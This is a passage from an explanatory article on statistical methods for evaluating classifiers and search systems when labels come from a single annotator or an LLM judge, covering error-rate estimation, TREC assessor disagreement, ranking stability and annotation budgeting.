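*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets a judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs. This is sensible, but the method still needs a source for each group's rates. A change in the mix of easy and hard cases matters less for Rogan–Gladen, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of correct answers between the calibration data and the test data. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while the study's own method was off by up to 14 points. When the mix was stable, however, the study's method needed fewer labels.

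These methods also save less human work than one might hope. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and test subjects. On a text benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairs would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to grade the outputs directly. On a benchmark with images, none would have. *The RAT* (2026) added up to 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones and concluded that if a judge accepts many wrong answers, a large number of its labels can't replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

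### Why one annotator's error rates stay unknown

The retailer cannot work out the employee's error rates just by comparing her labels with the tool's. On a yes-or-no question, two raters can produce four combinations of labels. The shares of the four combinations must add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. Three numbers are not enough to determine the five unknowns: the true share of hazards, and each rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

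The table of 100 letters used earlier to explain kappa makes this concrete. Put the tool in the colleague's place, so that both say "yes" to 5 letters, only the employee does to 5, only the tool does to 5, and neither does to 85. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly:

| Explanation | Hazards | Tool's accuracy | Tool's precision | Tool's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee made no mistakes | 10 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
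| The tool made no mistakes | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither gave false alarms, and each independently found half of the hazards | 20 | 90% | 100% | 50% |

Using the employee's labels as a gold standard means assuming the first explanation is correct. Labelling more letters would make the four shares more precise but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

A second annotator changes the count. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set it out for any number of raters, here including the tool:

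| Raters | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With two categories, two annotators and a tool give just enough numbers to estimate all the unknowns, provided that all three make their errors independently. Three sets of labels are also the minimum when there are more than two categories. With the retailer's five categories, one annotator and one tool give 24 free numbers to estimate 44 unknowns. Adding a second annotator gives 124 free numbers for 64 unknowns.

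*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a practical way to estimate raters' error rates. Researchers start with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority's choice for each item, and use it to calculate each rater's error rates. They then use those rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item, which gives more weight to the more accurate raters. They repeat both steps until the figures stop changing. This method cannot reveal a lone annotator's errors, because the initial guess is her own labels. She appears to have made no errors, and the calculation stops there.

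Walter and Irwig applied the same kind of model to the readings of three radiologists, who had each checked the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for a thickened lung lining. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. Treating the majority opinion as correct would have given lower miss rates of about 15%, 25% and 16%. The model's estimates of the miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the condition.

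The second radiologist looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that he may have used different criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes. If two raters share errors, the model treats their common answer as correct and attributes the error to the third. Three raters leave no degrees of freedom for testing whether errors are shared, whereas four leave six.

Using language models as the extra raters is therefore risky. In Mao's study of astronomy questions, the two newest models agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the human annotators. Combining their labels with one person's would probably make the person look like the worst rater, whether or not she was. Having one annotator label everything three times has a similar flaw, because her personal reading would appear in all three sets and be treated as the truth.

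Hui and Walter estimated error rates with only two raters by using two groups of items, one in which the condition is more common than in the other. Each group supplies three free numbers, which together are enough to solve for the six unknowns if the error rates are the same in both groups. They tried this on two tuberculosis skin tests, using data from a school district (where they estimated that 2.7% had the disease) and a sanatorium (72%). They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% missed among patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

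The retailer could try the same with letters about kettles and cushions, without hiring a second annotator. However, hazards may be harder to recognise in one group than in the other, and the employee and the tool may share errors because they read the same text. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests don't fit that description very well, and neither do the employee's and the tool's readings of the same letter.

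An archived draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that if nobody has compared a new test with patients' true condition, its maker should report agreement with the older test and make no claims about sensitivity or specificity. For a tool with a single-annotator gold standard, that would mean writing "agreed with our annotator on 86% of letters" instead of "86% accurate".

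### What the confidence interval leaves out

Researchers often put a confidence interval around a score. For 430 matches out of 500, the usual 95% interval is about 83% to 89%. It describes how much the score would vary if the retailer drew another 500 letters and gave them to the same employee. This includes variation from her random slips, since they would fall on different letters each time. It doesn't include the slips' average effect on the score, or the effect of choosing her rather than another annotator.

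In Wang and Sang's study of lost tool requests, the classifier's precision was 70% according to the first annotator's labels, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. The second annotator's figure (97.5%) and the final one (90%) both fall outside that interval.

If a retailer had several equally qualified employees label all the letters and averaged the tool's scores, the uncertainty would have two parts:

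standard error² ≈ *V*/*n* + *A*/*k*

Here *n* is the number of letters, *k* is the number of annotators, *V* is the variation between letters and *A* is the variation between the scores that different annotators would give. Labelling more letters shrinks only the first part. Imagine that scores vary between employees with a standard deviation of 4 points:

| Letters | Annotators | Margin from letters alone | Margin from letters and annotators |
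|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±3.0 points | ±8.4 points |
| 50,000 | 1 | ±0.3 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | 4 | ±3.0 points | ±5.0 points |

The last column can't be calculated in a single-annotator study, because one score doesn't show how much scores vary between people. Adding annotators doesn't remove mistakes that all of them make. Fiedler advises researchers to state which sources of randomness an interval covers. In a single-annotator study, they can say in one sentence that the interval covers the choice of items but not the choice of annotator.

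### When no single label is correct

The analysis so far assumes that each letter has one correct label. If both "delivery" and "product fault" are defensible for the cracked kettle lid, then *a*, *q* and *e* have no definite values for that letter, and no correction can recover a true accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method would still count the less common reading as a mistake. Walter and Irwig similarly warn that the observers who agree least with the majority aren't necessarily less accurate.

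A version of the bound still holds for the tool's agreement with the annotator's own considered reading. Chew and colleagues allow each annotator their own true label for an item, the one they would give if they made no slips. If the employee slipped on 3% of the letters, the tool's agreement with her considered reading is within 3 percentage points of its measured score. This is a narrower claim than accuracy, but a lone annotator can partly check it by relabelling.

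Most sets of letters contain both kinds of item. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, treats substantial disagreement on objective, safety-critical questions as a warning that calls for expert review. The retailer could therefore have a specialist decide whether a letter reports an electric shock. For a customer's main complaint, a score of 86% means the tool chose the same reading as this employee on 86% of the letters. If it scored 78% against her colleague's labels, both scores could be right.

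## Whether system rankings survive a change of annotator

Suppose the retailer's tool scores 86% against the employee's labels and 78% against her colleague's. If a rival tool scores 80% and 72%, the retailer can choose between the tools without deciding whose labels are right. Many researchers with only one annotator count on the ranking staying the same in this way. Tan and colleagues say that annotator bias should affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models, kinds of question and ways of presenting the articles, because everything is scored against the same gold standard, but they don't test this.

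The argument is reasonable for models, since a strict annotator will probably lower all their scores. It is weaker for kinds of question, because different questions use different labels. Tan and colleagues' own averages (F1, from 0 to 100) show how much this can matter:

| What the question asks for | Exact matches only | Extra detail accepted | Missing detail accepted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study populations with their sample size, location or both | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
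| Variables with their units, related variables, methods or effect sizes | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |

The questions about populations look harder if only exact matches count, and much easier if differences in detail are ignored. An annotator who described populations at the same level of detail as the models could therefore have reversed the order under exact matching.

### One assessor for each topic

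Researchers who evaluate search engines have tested the claim far more thoroughly, because their methods depend on it. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees traces these methods to a 1963 experiment at Cranfield. The test collections that Scholer and colleagues searched for duplicate documents come from this tradition. At TREC, the organisers pool the documents that competing systems rank highest for each topic. One assessor, often the person who wrote the topic, usually judges the whole pool, so each topic has its own small single-annotator gold standard.

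Critics objected that people disagree too much about relevance for one annotator's judgments to serve as a gold standard. Voorhees replied that the judgments are used to compare systems, so disagreement matters only if it changes how the systems rank.

In 1998, Voorhees published a test of whether system rankings survive a change of annotator, which she reported again in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). For each topic in the TREC-4 collection, two secondary assessors rejudged up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had marked relevant and up to 200 marked irrelevant. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, used 14 assessors in all.

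The assessors disagreed a great deal. The overlap between two assessors is the number of documents both mark relevant, divided by the number that at least one marks relevant. Overlap with the primary assessor was 0.42 for one secondary assessor and 0.49 for the other. The rejudged samples included most of the relevant documents but few of the irrelevant ones, so *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates that overlap across the full pools was lower, at about 0.30 and 0.35.

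To see whether this changed the ranking of the systems, Voorhees used Kendall's tau. It compares two rankings by looking at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the employee's labels rank five tools A, B, C, D, E and her colleague's labels rank them A, C, B, D, E. Of the ten pairs of tools, nine are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ) / 2, or 10% here.

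Voorhees had three sets of judgements for each of 48 topics, which gave 3⁴⁸ ways to choose one assessor's judgements per topic. She ranked the TREC-4 systems under different combinations, and NIST gives the mean tau between the rankings as 0.938. On average, about 3% of pairs of systems changed order between two rankings, which would be about 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems that searched the full collection. She found similar results with other topics, scoring measures and groups of assessors, and when she compared one person's judgements with a group's.

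A summary table by Parry and colleagues gives a lower tau, 0.890, for the same work. This figure probably comes from TREC-6, a second collection Voorhees studied. The table lists an overlap of 0.36 beside it, which is below both TREC-4 figures but close to the 0.33 that *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* calculates for TREC-6. A University of Waterloo team made the second set of TREC-6 judgements while preparing its own entry. Its members had a different background from the official assessors and worked differently, so a lower tau would not be surprising.

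Even 0.890 is reassuring, but it doesn't transfer directly to a study with one annotator, who applies the same habits to every item. Voorhees's assessors each judged some of the topics, so every ranking drew on several people, whose habits could partly cancel out.

Machine translation offers a closer test. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents, with three translators per document, and ranked the translation systems separately by each translator's marks. When two translators had marked the same documents, the average tau between their rankings was 0.85 for English to Chinese and 0.69 for English to German.

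With 13 Chinese systems, a tau of 0.85 means about 6 of 78 pairs changed order when one translator replaced another. With 15 German systems, a tau of 0.69 means about 16 of 105 pairs did. The German tau may be lower partly because two German translators shared at most about 50 documents, whereas two Chinese translators shared about 90. Both taus are below the 0.938 from TREC-4, as we would expect if mixing assessors had helped there.

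### New labels for an old collection

Parry and colleagues tested whether Voorhees's result still holds for modern search systems. They relabelled material for the 43 queries in a 2019 TREC collection. The overlap between annotators was only 0.15, but much of the disagreement came from using four grades of relevance. When the researchers merged the four grades into two, the overlap between the original and new labels rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, similar to Voorhees's TREC-4 figures.

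They scored systems by nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. In its common form, the calculation divides the grade *g* of the passage at each position *i* by a discount that grows down the list, and adds up the results:

DCG@10 = Σ *g*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to 10

Dividing this total by that of the best possible order gives nDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose a search returns only three passages, which an annotator grades 3, 0 and 2, and no other passages are relevant. The total is 3 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) gives 4.26, so the score is 0.94. If a second annotator grades the same passages 1, 0 and 3, the score is 0.69.

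The new labels lowered most systems' scores but largely preserved their order. Mean tau with the original ranking was 0.897 for mixtures of original and new labels, and 0.879 for new labels alone.

Some systems nevertheless moved far in the ranking. Systems that match keywords mostly kept their places, but those that used GPT-4o to reorder results from BM25, an older keyword method, fell significantly. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder results from ColBERT, a neural search model, fell less. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate the rankings of larger ones, often rose.

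Parry and colleagues also asked how well a person would do if scored as a search system. They sorted the passages by the new annotators' average grade and scored this order against the original labels, which gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best systems, including RankZephyr, already reach 0.78 to 0.80, so there is little room left for a higher score to clearly mean better search. A score far above 0.81 could mean that a system predicts the original assessors' opinions better than other competent people can.

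That ceiling is approximate because it depends on eight researchers who had to guess what each searcher wanted. People with a fuller description might have matched the original labels more closely. The ceiling also applies mainly to the top of the list. Within the first 100 results, the annotators found 86% of the relevant passages and the leading systems found about 67%.

### Tuning to one person's labels

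A system can overfit to the original assessors even if nobody trains it on their labels. Developers try several versions, score each on the same collection and keep the best. Some versions win because they are better, and others because they happen to resolve ambiguous queries the way the assessors did. Other researchers then train new models to imitate the winners, and the new models inherit both the real improvements and the assessors' interpretations.

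Suppose the retailer's developers try 20 equally good versions of the tool's prompt, and 50 of the 500 letters are ambiguous. If each version has an even chance of matching the employee on each ambiguous letter, it will match her on 25 of them on average. The best of the 20 will match her on about 32, which raises its score by 1.3 percentage points. This gain disappears if a colleague labels the ambiguous letters independently of her. Repeated rounds of tuning could raise the score by up to 5 points without improving the tool.

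Overfitting could explain why some systems fell under the new labels, but the evidence from the 2019 collection is mixed. Parry and colleagues think the GPT-4o systems most likely fell because such models are influenced by the order in which they receive the passages. RankZephyr learned from other models' rankings, which should pass on the assessors' preferences, yet it often rose. Their results make overfitting a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that it caused the changes in rank.

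### Why a high tau can hide a change at the top

Kendall's tau counts every pair of systems equally, and in a large evaluation the systems in most pairs are easy to tell apart. Twenty tools make 190 pairs. If a new annotator reverses the order of the top three and leaves the rest alone, the retailer would buy a different tool, but only three pairs change and tau is still (187 − 3) / 190 = 0.97.

Experiments that replace human labels with a model's labels show how large the difference can be. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined an evaluation of 75 search systems at TREC 2024. Human assessors had judged the results, and so had UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model to grade relevance. These are the correlations between the two rankings:

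| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Approximate share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 6% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The system that ranked first under UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth under the human labels. Another fell from fifth to 28th, but its developers had built it to exploit automatic judging.

The human assessors had judged only 27 queries, few enough for chance alone to reorder closely matched systems. The comparison also doesn't directly test replacing one human with another. But tau is calculated the same way in both cases, so the high taus found by Voorhees and by Parry and colleagues don't show that the leading systems would keep their order.

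Clarke and Dietz also simulated an extreme case of tuning to one set of labels. They used UMBRELA's grades to reorder every system's results, then scored the new results with the same grades. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with these grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top five systems, tau between the automatic and human rankings was −0.40, which means seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order.

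Changing the role given to a model judge can have a similar but less extreme effect. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge relevance from different perspectives, such as a subject expert's or an evidence checker's. System rankings stayed stable with the larger models, as most of Mao's comparisons did under three judges, but were less stable with the smaller ones. The changes were concentrated in certain kinds of system, so an average across all systems could again hide them.

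For Tan and colleagues, this makes the size of the gap important. When the models read all of a discipline's articles at once, their F1 scores on the simplest questions about each study were:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-122B | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 68.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 65.7 |

A second annotator would probably still rank the top model above the bottom one, but could easily reorder the bottom three. MiniMax's position is uncertain even with the same annotator, because its score on these questions had a standard deviation of 18.4 points across runs.

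### Errors that lean one way

The direction of an annotator's errors can matter more than their number. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* describes simulations by Carterette and Soboroff (2010), who varied how often assessors mislabelled documents. Conservative assessors, who are reluctant to call a document relevant, left the ranking of systems stable, but liberal assessors, who call too many documents relevant, disrupted it. Mohtadi and colleagues summarise the work as showing that systematic errors can shift rankings even when agreement on individual labels remains high.

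The rarity of relevant documents probably explains much of this. Imagine a pool of 1,000 documents, of which 80 are relevant:

| | Conservative assessor | Liberal assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents marked relevant | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Irrelevant documents marked relevant | 0 of 920 | 40 of 920 |
| Correct labels | 96% | 96% |
| Share of "relevant" labels that are correct | 100% | 67% |

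Both assessors make 40 errors. Under the conservative assessor's labels, systems still get credit only for finding relevant documents, though fewer of those documents are labeled relevant. A third of the liberal assessor's "relevant" labels are wrong, and any system that returns those documents gets undeserved credit. If the liberal assessor accepts anything that contains the words of the query, systems that match keywords will gain the most.

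A conservative annotator can still distort the ranking, however. If the employee marks only obvious safety hazards and one tool is better at spotting subtle ones, that tool will lose credit for finding them. A ranking can reverse whenever the annotator's errors favour one tool, as they did for tools X and Y.

A system's score can also depend on whether the people who help produce its results share the assessor's views. In one task of TREC's Legal Track, teams put a lot of human work into finding documents for lawsuits. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that correcting the assessors' errors in that task changed the systems' relative scores considerably. A tool whose developers consulted the employee about difficult letters would have a similar advantage if she also supplied the gold standard.

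### More items or more annotators

A team that can collect more labels has to choose between labeling new items and having more people label the same ones. Riley and colleagues simulated this choice with their translation data, comparing studies that rated *n* documents once with studies that rated *n*/2 documents twice.

They measured stability on pairs of simulated studies with the same design. A pair counted as stable only if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study had the same direction in the second. This is much stricter than tau, which they found was dominated by systems that were easy to tell apart. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable in both languages.

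A simple model shows why. Suppose the retailer wants to estimate the average gap in quality between two tools and can pay for *B* ratings of each tool. Let *r* be the number of people who rate each item, *D* the variation in the gap from item to item, and *R* the variation between people rating the same item. Then

standard error² = *rD*/*B* + *R*/*B*

Rating each item twice doubles the first term, because it halves the number of items, but leaves the second term unchanged. If *D* and *R* are equal, the margin of error grows by about 22%.

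This does not support having only one annotator, because the formula treats each rating as coming from a newly chosen person, and Riley and colleagues spread the single ratings over six or seven translators. If one person rates everything, that person's preference for one tool never averages out. When Riley and colleagues gave most of the work to a few translators, rankings became more stable for English to Chinese but less stable for English to German.

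Their clearest result is that having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of rankings for English to German, compared with assigning the versions at random. This supports part of Tan and colleagues' reasoning, that a shared annotator makes comparisons more consistent. But Riley and colleagues warn that reducing variation might move a ranking further from the true one.

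*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) recommends more annotators per item. It cites an earlier study of five datasets, by some of the same researchers, in which adding labels to each item improved the reliability of evaluations more than adding items did. That study suggested more than ten labels per item.

In the newer study, they simulated two models from real human ratings. One model's answers had the same spread as people's answers. The other's were similar, except that the researchers had randomly altered 30% of them. They then looked for the smallest total number of labels that could reliably show that the first model was better. The last column gives the number of labels per item that worked best at that total:

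| Material | What the measure compares | Total labels | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Most common label | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Share of people choosing each label | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Share of people choosing each label | 1,000 | 20 |

The two research groups measure different things. Riley and colleagues want to know which system is better on average, so they benefit from more documents. Pandita and colleagues need many people for every item when they compare the shares of people who choose each label. If 60% of customers would find a reply rude, one customer's label can't distinguish a model that predicts 60% from one that predicts 100%. When opinion is closely divided, even establishing the most common label can take many people,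 which may be why the chatbot conversations needed 40 labels each. For the most common label on online comments, Pandita and colleagues found that one label per item was enough.

Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring who gave each label makes an evaluation look too certain. In the toxicity data, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation ignored this grouping, 500 labels seemed enough to compare the models by the most common label, but 2,500 were needed when the batches were kept together. A gold standard from one annotator is the extreme case of this grouping.

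For sorting letters, then, the retailer should usually spend its money on more letters and divide them among several people. If only one person can do the main labelling, a second person can still test the choice between two tools by labelling only the letters on which the tools disagree. Suppose tool A matches the employee on 430 of the 500 letters and tool B on 410, and the tools disagree on 100. She agrees with A on 55 of those, B on 35 and neither on 10. A colleague labels the same 100 letters without seeing her labels or the tools' answers, and agrees with A on 42, B on 46 and neither on 12. From these 100 extra labels, the retailer learns that tool A's four-point lead depends on the employee's reading of the letters.
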